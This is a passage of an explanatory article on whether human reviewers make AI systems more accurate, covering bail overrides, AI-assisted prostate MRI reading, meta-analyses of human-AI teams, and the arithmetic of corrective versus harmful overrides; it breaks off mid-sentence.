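# Measuring whether human reviewers make an AI system more accurate

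## Human review of AI outputs and the claim that it improves them

In human review of AI outputs, an AI system produces an answer to a case, such as a diagnosis, risk rating, grade or draft letter, and a person can change that answer before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, courts and government offices use forms of human review partly for accountability, and in some settings the law requires it. The case for it nearly always includes a claim that it improves accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) describe the hope that the person will add information the algorithm lacks and correct its wrong predictions. They also note that the person may bring back the biases and mistakes that made an algorithm attractive.

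Human review makes an AI system more accurate if the final decisions are right more often than the system's own outputs would have been. Measuring this requires scoring two sets of decisions on the same cases. The decisions of the system alone are its outputs, taken as final. The decisions of the reviewed system are those that stand after a person has seen the outputs and could change them. A final decision that differs from the system's output is an override. A reviewer who never overrides adds nothing to accuracy, however carefully they read the cases, because the two sets of decisions are identical.

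"AI system" is a loose term here. Much of the evidence comes from scoring tools simple enough to work through on paper. The rest comes from newer systems such as large language models, which generate text after being trained on large amounts of it.

### What reviewers do

Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there get a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. The report also makes a recommendation, which is always to detain if the new-arrest score is 6. Judges also see information the algorithm does not use, such as a detailed description of the charges or an officer's note about mental illness. They generally decide from the report before the hearing, which tends to last under five minutes, and they may depart from the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18%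 of cases overall. The rate was about 12% when the algorithm recommended release and more than 50% when it recommended detention.

Some clinics now use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. A clinician reads the draft, edits it and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafting between 2023 and 2025, most of them on simulated or de-identified messages. In the real-world pilots, clinicians made fairly little use of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. Those edits did not necessarily correct errors. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some edits may only have shortened a correct reply. Researchers often measure edit distance (how much of the text changed), which does not distinguish corrections from other changes.

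In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to find errors in exam grades awarded by OpenAI's o4-mini model. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades, on what they thought the model was bad at, or on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade.

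The bail judge reviews every case, which is what most people mean by a "human in the loop". Under referral, the system decides most cases itself and passes on only some, typically those where its confidence is low. This limits how much review can improve accuracy, because reviewers never see the errors in the cases the system keeps. If a system makes ten errors in 100 cases and refers 20 cases, and five of the errors are among the 80 it keeps, even a flawless reviewer can correct only the other five.

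Monitoring is an even looser form of review, in which the system runs while a person watches for failures and steps in to overwrite a decision, change an input or hand the matter to someone else. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work for such a person to be effective: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when intervention is needed, control over his or her own actions (which a very tired overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Their workshop suggests that review in practice can differ from the official procedure. Participants were asked to check all the answers, but some in effect checked only a sample.

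The system must also give an answer for people to review. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions about Bail* presents a four-step range by the economist Alex Albright: people get no algorithmic information, they get predictions, they get predictions with recommendations, or rules dictate the outcome and no person decides. Only a recommendation makes it obvious what the system alone would have done. A risk score of 4, for example, becomes a decision only after someone picks a cut-off.

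Any form of human review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* gives the example of a physician who relies too heavily on an AI system to question its results, which may lead to worse care for patients.

### Accuracy on 100 cases

To score any decision, researchers need a reference answer that they treat as correct. In medicine, it may come from a definitive test. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues) explains that when no such test exists, researchers often ask a panel of experts to judge whether the condition is present, using several kinds of patient information.

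Here is an invented system that reads 100 scans for a disease, scored against the reference answers.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System output "disease" | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| System output "no disease" | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right: 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of the diseased cases that it flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the healthy cases that it clears, 72 of 80, or 90%. Prevalence is how common the disease is among the cases, here 20%. The four fit together:

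accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

A system's accuracy can therefore change with the share of patients who have the disease, even if the system itself stays the same. If only 5% of patients have the disease, a system with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 89.5%.

A reviewer who changes every "disease" output to "no disease" would miss every sick patient. These changes would lower accuracy from 88% to 80% at 20% prevalence, but raise it from 89.5% to 95% at 5% prevalence. A study that reports accuracy without sensitivity and specificity could therefore make such a reviewer look successful.

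### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether a clinician's judgment or a statistical rule predicts human behaviour more accurately. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl also gave both sides the same information, in a form that a rule can process. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His comparison therefore fits bail decisions far better than it fits replies to worried patients.

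The earliest study that Meehl found was a parole study from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had held a job before, scored each 0 or 1 and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his sums with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. When the psychiatrists forecast that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. When they forecast a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. The sums were right 86% and 51% of the time. (These are shares of forecasts that came true, not sensitivity or specificity.) The formula was at most one percentage point ahead of the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast, but it made a forecast for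 every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. Recht reports that in a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions, mechanical rules did better than clinicians by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in under 6%. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, 52% of 48 predictions favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician. "Formulas beat experts" is a fair summary of these results, though a very large share of them were near-ties.

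Recht's explanation is that the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Suppose a group of people have identical records on the available data, and 70% of them reoffend. Predicting "will reoffend" for everyone is right 70% of the time. A clinician who sees only the same records might predict "will reoffend" for 70% of the group and "won't" for the other 30%. Because the records don't distinguish these people, the clinician would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, or 58%. Varying the prediction within the group can't be expected to beat giving everyone the more likely one. This holds only if the future resembles the past and the formula has the rates right.

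It also requires that the person know nothing the formula leaves out, as Meehl recognized. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that will lower the estimate to nearly zero. This "broken leg" argument, that a person may know a decisive fact the formula lacks, is still the best reason to expect human review to improve accuracy. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such facts. He insisted only that someone count how often their exceptions turn out right, because reviewers can also think they have found a decisive fact when they haven't.

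### When people adjust the formula

Meehl compared people's predictions with a formula's. In review, the person instead starts from the formula's output and decides whether to change it. The longest record of people doing this comes from correctional services. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) examined a tool used in Quebec, in which an officer scores 43 items about a convicted person and the total places that person in one of five risk categories, from very low to very high. The procedure applies the broken-leg argument by then letting the officer move the person up or down a category based on factors that the tool measures badly or leaves out.

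Overrides have mostly made risk ratings less accurate. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) gathered 21 studies of eight tools that rate the risk of reoffending. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the studies that analysed people with overridden ratings separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. Both figures describe the same people, so the drop can't come from officers having picked harder cases. Frechette and Lussier cite a larger gap among 38,689 people in Ontario, with an AUC of 0.740 for the tool and 0.456 for the override. They also cite one study in which overrides helped, but it included only 19 overrides.

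Officers mostly override upward. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, on the Ontario tool, found overrides in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of them raised the risk level. A higher category can bring closer supervision, and if supervision prevents some reoffending, a justified override will look like a mistake in the data. Frechette and Lussier conclude that overrides stem from a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it, so some officers may be asking for more supervision rather than forecasting reoffending. This probably weakens the finding that overrides reduce accuracy, but it seems unlikely to show that they improve it.

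The bail study comes closest to testing the broken-leg argument directly. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being stricter or more lenient. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

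The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the algorithm's data. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so they must have been making good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which means the extra information made their decisions worse. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. But both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so a court could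 not have told them apart by counting overrides alone.

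## Three comparisons that answer different questions

The bail study compared judges who had seen an algorithm's recommendation with the algorithm alone. Most experiments on people working with AI compare people who have the AI's help with people who don't. Either result can be summarized as "human plus AI works", although on the same data, people with the AI's help can do better in one comparison and worse in the other.

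Let H be the accuracy of the unaided human, a person who decides the cases without seeing the system's outputs. Let A be the accuracy of the system alone and R the accuracy of the reviewed system. If researchers measure all three on the same cases, they can work out these differences:

benefit of assistance = R − H

added value of review = R − A

complementarity = R − max(H, A)

The benefit of assistance shows whether the AI helps the person. The added value of review shows whether the person helps the AI. Complementarity is positive only when the combination is more accurate than the better of the two alone, since max(H, A) means whichever of H and A is larger. (Many papers call complementarity "synergy" and the benefit of assistance "human augmentation".)

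A line of algebra accounts for most of the confusion between them:

R − H = (R − A) + (A − H)

The benefit of assistance therefore includes any lead the AI already had over the person. If the AI is much more accurate, people can improve a lot by copying most of its answers, yet still do worse than the AI alone by changing correct ones. This happens whenever H < R < A.

Complementarity always equals the smaller of the other two differences. When the AI is more accurate than the person, that is the added value of review. When the person is more accurate, complementarity is smaller than the added value of review, and review can improve on the AI even though the person would have done better alone.

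Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments that ended up in each of these positions.

| Task | Unaided human | AI alone | Together | Benefit of assistance | Added value of review | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |
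| Summarizing posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

The hotel and bird results come from the same researchers, who used the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AIs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, which is a reasonable guess. In the summarizing task, people's edits improved the AI's draft, but people who wrote without the AI produced better summaries.

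Which difference matters depends on the decision being made. A hospital that must have a radiologist sign every report can judge whether the software is worth having by the benefit of assistance, which is how much more accurate radiologists are with the software than without it. The hospital can't use that number to claim that the radiologist's review makes the software's output more accurate.

### Prostate scans read with and without AI

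In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of readers without AI, readers with AI and the AI alone, though they set out to test only whether AI helped the readers. The 61 readers came from 53 centres in 17 countries. The 360 examinations came from men with suspected prostate cancer, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer (here, anything above the lowest grade). The AI combined the top five algorithms from an international competition. It showed readers a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10.

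Each reader assessed 60 of the examinations twice. In the first session, they had the AI's help for half of them. Four weeks later, they read all 60 again in a new order, with the AI's help for the other half. This lets the researchers compare each reader's answers with and without help on the same scans, and the gap makes it harder for readers to remember their earlier answers.

Readers gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Each cut-off gives a different sensitivity and specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under this curve is the AUC already used for the risk-rating tools. For example, if two sick patients score 80 and 40 and two healthy patients score 60 and 10, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of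 one sick and one healthy patient, so the area is 0.75.

The readers' AUC was 0.882 without AI and 0.916 with it. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947. The benefit of assistance was about +0.03, and the added value of review was about −0.03. Seeing the AI's output closed roughly half of the 0.065 gap between the unaided readers and the AI. Complementarity was also negative, because the AI alone had a higher AUC than the unaided readers and the assisted readers did not match it.

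The article's title and summary of findings mention only the benefit of AI assistance. The figure for the AI alone appears later, where Twilt and colleagues comment on it and suggest that readers might have gained more with longer training. They also suggest a form of referral in which the AI diagnoses some patients by itself.

Twilt and colleagues tested for significance only between readers with AI and readers without it, so they didn't test the −0.03 shortfall against the AI alone. The 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of values that fit the data) were 0.893 to 0.938 for readers with AI and 0.927 to 0.968 for the AI alone. The slight overlap doesn't show whether the difference is significant, because both figures describe the same examinations. That depends on the interval around the difference, and estimating it takes statistical methods built for several readers and cases.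 The AI was also tested under familiar conditions. All the scans came from the four European centres in the project that developed it, 84% of them from one manufacturer's machines, and the researchers had chosen an AI that had already outperformed radiologists there. Readers might add more on scans that the AI handles less well.

An AUC also measures how well scores rank patients, but the decision to biopsy is yes or no. When a score of 3 or more on the radiologists' usual five-point scale counted as positive, AI raised the readers' sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Since 34% of the patients had significant cancer, these figures imply that accuracy rose from about 63% to about 66%. Calculating the AI's own accuracy would require choosing a cut-off for its score, and the added value of review would depend on that choice.

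Two other results in the study are easy to misread as evidence about review. With the AI, AUC rose by 0.053 for less experienced readers and by 0.018 for experts. This difference is expected from the algebra, because a weaker reader has more to gain from following a strong AI. It doesn't show that less experienced readers are better reviewers. Readers also changed their score for the patient between the two sessions in 33% of assessments. That figure compares a reader's two opinions with each other, so it isn't an override rate, and a reader who moved towards the AI's answer was overriding it less.

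### How often combinations beat the better party

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or rated quality, the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

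People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations did worse than the better party when that was the AI (g = −0.54), but improved on it when it was the human (g = 0.46).

The −0.23 measures complementarity, not the average effect of adding people to an AI. The paper's supplement gives that effect, the added value of review, as g = +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so on average people, if anything, improved on the AI. This average is of little use, though, because it mixes two very different groups. Compared with the AI alone, adding people lowered performance by 0.53 in the 249 results where the AI was better than the human, and raised it by 2.20 in the 121 where the human was better. The average therefore depends heavily on how many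 experiments of each kind researchers ran. For a system that outperforms its reviewers, the relevant figure is −0.53.

Taking the better party as the baseline also makes the test slightly harder to pass than it appears. Both averages contain some luck, and choosing the higher one after the fact tends to favor the party that got lucky. An organization choosing between a human and an AI has to decide before seeing the results. The bias should be small when one party is far ahead and matters most when they are close.

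The selection of studies is a bigger problem for anyone interested in review. Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments that didn't test humans working without AI. Measuring the added value of review only requires comparing the system alone with the reviewed system, so a study that made only that comparison would not have qualified. The experiments they did include seldom resembled review of a running system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back through the 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. Only two of the 370 results came from experiments in which the AI's decision took effect unless the person vetoed it. All 370 came from artificial settings rather than routine practice. Most involved older kinds of AI than today's text generators, and in 65 the experimenters only pretended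 to use an AI.

The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Of the 370 results, the 336 from tasks that involved choosing an answer or giving a number showed an average loss of 0.27 against the better party. The 34 from tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, but with so few results that could easily be chance.

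In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an earlier draft raises a different objection, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, which barely affect average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose a reviewer prevents one error that would have done 100 units of harm and makes ten new ones that do 1 unit each. The reviewer gets nine fewer cases right than the AI alone but reduces total harm by 90 units. Average accuracy can miss this benefit, as the referee objected, but that doesn't establish that reviewers catch the rare errors. Testing that means weighting errors by severity and then comparing R with A as before.

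Berger and colleagues think the experiments were also unfair to people because participants seldom had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Complementarity averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

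This is a plausible account of how people might learn when to trust an AI, but the evidence for it is weak so far. None of the experiments randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback. Feedback is also sometimes unavailable. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come to court.

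Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. They report a benefit of assistance of 0.53 and a complementarity of −0.35. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so these estimates are somewhat uncertain.

Of 1,955 results from 420 papers, only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to test for complementarity. The other 91% show whether people did better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without people.

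### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court may enter a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assistant, built from a large language model, that checks whether the creditor's papers meet seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on.

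The researchers recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. According to the abstract, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The 6.0% is a relative difference. Accuracy was about 88.4% without the assistant and 93.7% with it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points.

The abstract alone shows that the assistant helped the students, but not whether the students improved on the assistant's own accuracy. Its results are equally compatible with the students adding 3.7 percentage points to an assistant that was right 90% of the time on its own, or taking 3.3 points away from one that was right 97% of the time.

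Worledge and colleagues report the assistant's own accuracy later in the paper. Students working with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh. Averaged over all seven, the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time. Of the 5.3 points that students gained from assistance, 4.3 therefore came from the assistant being more accurate than students working alone, and 1.0 came from what the students added to the assistant's accuracy.

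So the added value of review was positive here, unlike in the prostate study, but small. Each group produced 204 case reviews, so a difference of one percentage point on one requirement is about two decisions. Worledge and colleagues note that they haven't shown the students' lead over the assistant to be statistically significant. The students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case. Court staff have more practice but less time, and it's hard to say which difference would matter more. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

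Accuracy is also a weak measure here because most requirements were satisfied. A reviewer who ticked "satisfied" every time would have missed all 89 defects in the 204 reviews and still been right about 94% of the time, as often as the students with the assistant. The students found 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it, which is better evidence that the assistant was useful. The paper gives the accuracy of the assistant alone but not the number of defects it found, so it's unclear whether the students' extra point over the assistant came from finding defects or from dismissing false alarms.

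Worledge and colleagues also observe that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. This is consistent with a one-point improvement because the students also rejected many correct recommendations. The accuracy figures imply that the assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations across the 204 reviews and that the students working with it made about 90 wrong decisions. If they corrected over half of the 104, roughly 40 or more of their 90 errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations.

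## How corrective and harmful overrides add up to a gain or a loss

The gain or loss from review is always the number of errors that people correct minus the number of correct outputs that they make wrong, as it was with the law students in Los Angeles.

On any case, the system's output is right or wrong, and so is the final decision. If both are right or both are wrong, the case counts the same towards both accuracies. That leaves the corrective overrides, which turn a wrong output into a right decision, and the harmful overrides, which turn a right output into a wrong decision. So:

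added value of review = share of cases with a corrective override − share of cases with a harmful override

It helps to separate how good the system is from what the reviewer does. Let e be the system's error rate. Let r be the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the false-override rate, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Corrective overrides then make up e × r of all cases, and harmful overrides make up (1 − e) × f:

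added value of review = e·r − (1 − e)·f

Review improves accuracy when the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by e·f gives the break-even condition:

r / f > (1 − e) / e

Reviewers make a system more accurate when their probability of correcting a wrong output, divided by their probability of making a correct output wrong, is greater than the system's ratio of correct to wrong outputs. A system that is right 95% of the time produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so its reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to make a correct one wrong.

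These equations follow from counting alone, so they hold no matter who makes the changes. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) use the same equations for language models that revise existing answers.

The two accuracies alone don't reveal r and f. Reitich gives the example of GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right at first and 183 right after reconsidering its answers. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. The catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. An organization that wants to know what its reviewers contribute therefore has to keep each original output next to the final decision. (The usual significance test also needs the counts of both kinds of override.)

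Experiments on AI advice often report two measures that are easy to mistake for these rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that people in such experiments answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. "Relative AI reliance" is how often they give up a wrong first answer when the advice is correct. Both measures exclude cases where the first answer agreed with the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 cases. A person's first answer is right on 20 of them and matches the AI's wrong answer on the other 30. If the person keeps 18 of the 20 right answers and leaves the other 30 unchanged, relative self-reliance is 90%, but the catch rate is 18 out of 50, or 36%.

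### The same reviewer with a weak and a strong system

If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs will, on average, lower accuracy to about 94.2%. Over 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but also spoils an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs. If the reviewer spoiled only 2% of the correct outputs, there would be 19 harmful overrides and 20 corrective ones, and accuracy would rise to 95.1%.

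If the original reviewer, with the 3% false-override rate, checks a system that is right 80% of the time, there are 200 errors and 800 correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 80 of the errors and spoils 24 of the correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 85.6%.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Corrective overrides per 1,000 cases | Harmful overrides per 1,000 cases | Accuracy of the reviewed system |
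|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% |

So the same reviewer can help a weak system and harm a strong one. The break-even condition can also be written as e > f / (r + f), which means this reviewer improves any system with an error rate above about 7% and worsens any system with a lower one. Reitich points out that if a system is right 95% of the time, a false-override rate above 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, causes a loss even if the reviewer corrects every error.

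Zhang asked language models to reconsider their answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was initially right on 17% of a set of arithmetic problems, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B was initially right on 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Each corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but the small model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, compared with 5.4% for the large one. The small model still gained 25.5 percentage points in accuracy, with 381 answers corrected and 44 spoiled, while the large model lost 1.1 points, with 122 corrected and 159 spoiled. The large model lost accuracy despite spoiling a smaller share of its right answers because it had many more of them to begin with.

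Human reviewers can have much worse override rates than the reviewer in the example. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants in one condition overrode 29.1% of the AI's incorrect recommendations and adopted 81.6% of the correct ones, which implies a false-override rate of about 18%. A reviewer with these rates would improve accuracy only if the system were wrong on more than roughly 39% of cases, and few organizations would deploy a system with so many errors. The 39% figure is approximate because the two rates may not describe exactly the same participants.

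Some planning tools assume that reviewers are always correct. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this in studying which cases to send for review. In the equation, r = 1 and f = 0, so the added value of reviewing every case is e. Such reviewers add less when the system is better, but they can never make it worse. The paper presents this assumption as a deliberate simplification. It's reasonable for studying how to spend a review budget, but it can't help anyone decide whether to have reviewers at all.

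Which rate is more worth improving depends on the system's error rate, e. Lowering the false-override rate, f, by one percentage point raises accuracy by 1 − e points, while raising the catch rate, r, by one point raises it by e points. For a system that is right 95% of the time, lowering f by one point therefore improves accuracy as much as raising r by 19 points. Training that urges reviewers to be more suspicious of such a system could easily lower accuracy, since it may raise both rates.

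*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has some evidence on how to lower f. It compares two ways of using human judgment on ten datasets where the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person makes a choice, sees the AI's advice and may switch. In the other, a person and the AI choose separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Tie-breaking was more accurate because it accepted more of the AI's correct answers, though it filtered out no more of the AI's errors. People who saw the advice rarely gave up their own choice for the AI's correct one, whereas tie-breakers tended to side with the AI when it was correct. Tie-breaking takes a second person's time on every disagreement.

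### When the system changes, so do the rates

The worked example keeps r and f fixed as the system improves. This simplifies the arithmetic but probably overstates how much reviewers help, because a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Face recognition software scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches, but those that remain are pairs of people whom the algorithm scores as more alike. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also find these remaining errors harder to detect. The researchers ran nearly nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs through four commercial algorithms and selected false matches at three levels of strictness. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one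 algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

The volunteers could detect false matches, but did so less often at the stricter settings. Their success also varied across the four algorithms, although the algorithms performed comparably. If an agency switches to a stricter setting, its reviewers may therefore have fewer errors to correct and correct a smaller share of them. The volunteers never saw the algorithm's decisions, so the study measures whether people can see the errors, which is only part of a catch rate. Edakoth and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring false matches within each level, so volunteers would probably do better on typical false matches.

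Reviewers can do well when they have information that the faulty output doesn't reflect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child-welfare hotline where call workers saw a risk score for each report and decided whether to screen it in. For a time, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Researchers later recalculated the scores and looked at cases that should have had the highest ones. Call workers screened in about the same share of these cases however low the displayed score was, which suggests that they recognized the risk from other information. This evidence from a real workplace is encouraging, but it only covers scores that differed from what the tool should have displayed. A mistake in the model itself might be much harder to notice. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right about the child.

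Even with the same system and reviewers, r and f can differ between easy and hard cases. Reitich found that rates pooled over arithmetic problems of varying complexity could predict poorly once the mix of problems changed, and that separate rates for each level of complexity did better on average. The rates a hospital measures on routine scans may not hold in a clinic that gets the difficult ones.

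### How often an override has to be right

In a yes-or-no decision, every override is either corrective, because it changes a wrong output to the right one, or harmful, because it does the reverse. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are corrective.

This rule is easy to apply, but the share of overrides that are right is a poor measure of the reviewer's skill. The reviewer in the worked example was equally good at catching errors and equally prone to spoiling correct outputs with both systems. Yet with the 95% system, 41% of the reviewer's 48.5 overrides per 1,000 cases were right, compared with 77% of 104 with the 80% system.

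When there are more than two possible answers, overrides can raise accuracy even if fewer than half of them are right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, note that people who see a wrong AI suggestion can follow it, give the right answer or give a different wrong answer. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose that out of 100 overrides, 40 are corrective, 30 are harmful and 30 replace one wrong answer with another. Only 40% of the overrides are right, but the reviewed system gets ten more cases right than the system alone. Overrides raise accuracy whenever the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases the reviewer changes, here 40 against 30. With only two possible answers, those two shares must add up to 100%, so the reviewer has to be right on more than half of the changed cases.

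Errors are also harder to correct when a question has more possible answers, because the reviewer has to know which answer is right as well as that the output is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment that separated noticing an error from correcting it by telling language models whether their first answers to four-choice questions were wrong. A model that drops its wrong answer and guesses at random among the other three will be right a third of the time. All five models were more accurate when told which answers were wrong than when they reflected unaided, but only by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

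The same would apply to a human reviewer who is good at spotting errors but can't tell which answer is right. If this reviewer suspected 80 outputs on four-choice questions and was right about 60 of them, guessing among the remaining answers would correct 20 of the 60 errors and spoil all 20 correct outputs, for no net gain. On yes-or-no questions, the same suspicions would correct all 60 errors and spoil 20 correct outputs, for a net gain of 40.

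### When some errors cost more than others

The break-even condition can also allow for errors of unequal severity. Zhang does this by multiplying the harmful changes by a weight λ, the cost of spoiling a right answer relative to the benefit of correcting a wrong one. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, review is then worthwhile if

e·r > λ·(1 − e)·f

If a harmful override does three times as much damage as a corrective one does good, reviewers of a system that is 95% accurate need a catch rate 57 times their false-override rate to break even, instead of 19 times. Zhang's experiments use only λ = 1, which weights the two kinds of override equally and so measures ordinary accuracy.

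A single weight is too crude for many decisions, because the cost of an override depends on its direction. Suppose that missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A reviewer who changes "disease" to "no disease" might remove a false alarm, saving 1 unit of harm, or might miss a disease, costing 9. If p is the probability that the system is wrong, the change is worth making only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, so the reviewer should be more than 90% sure. For a change from "no disease" to "disease", the costs swap places, and a probability above 10% is enough. In general, the reviewer should override if

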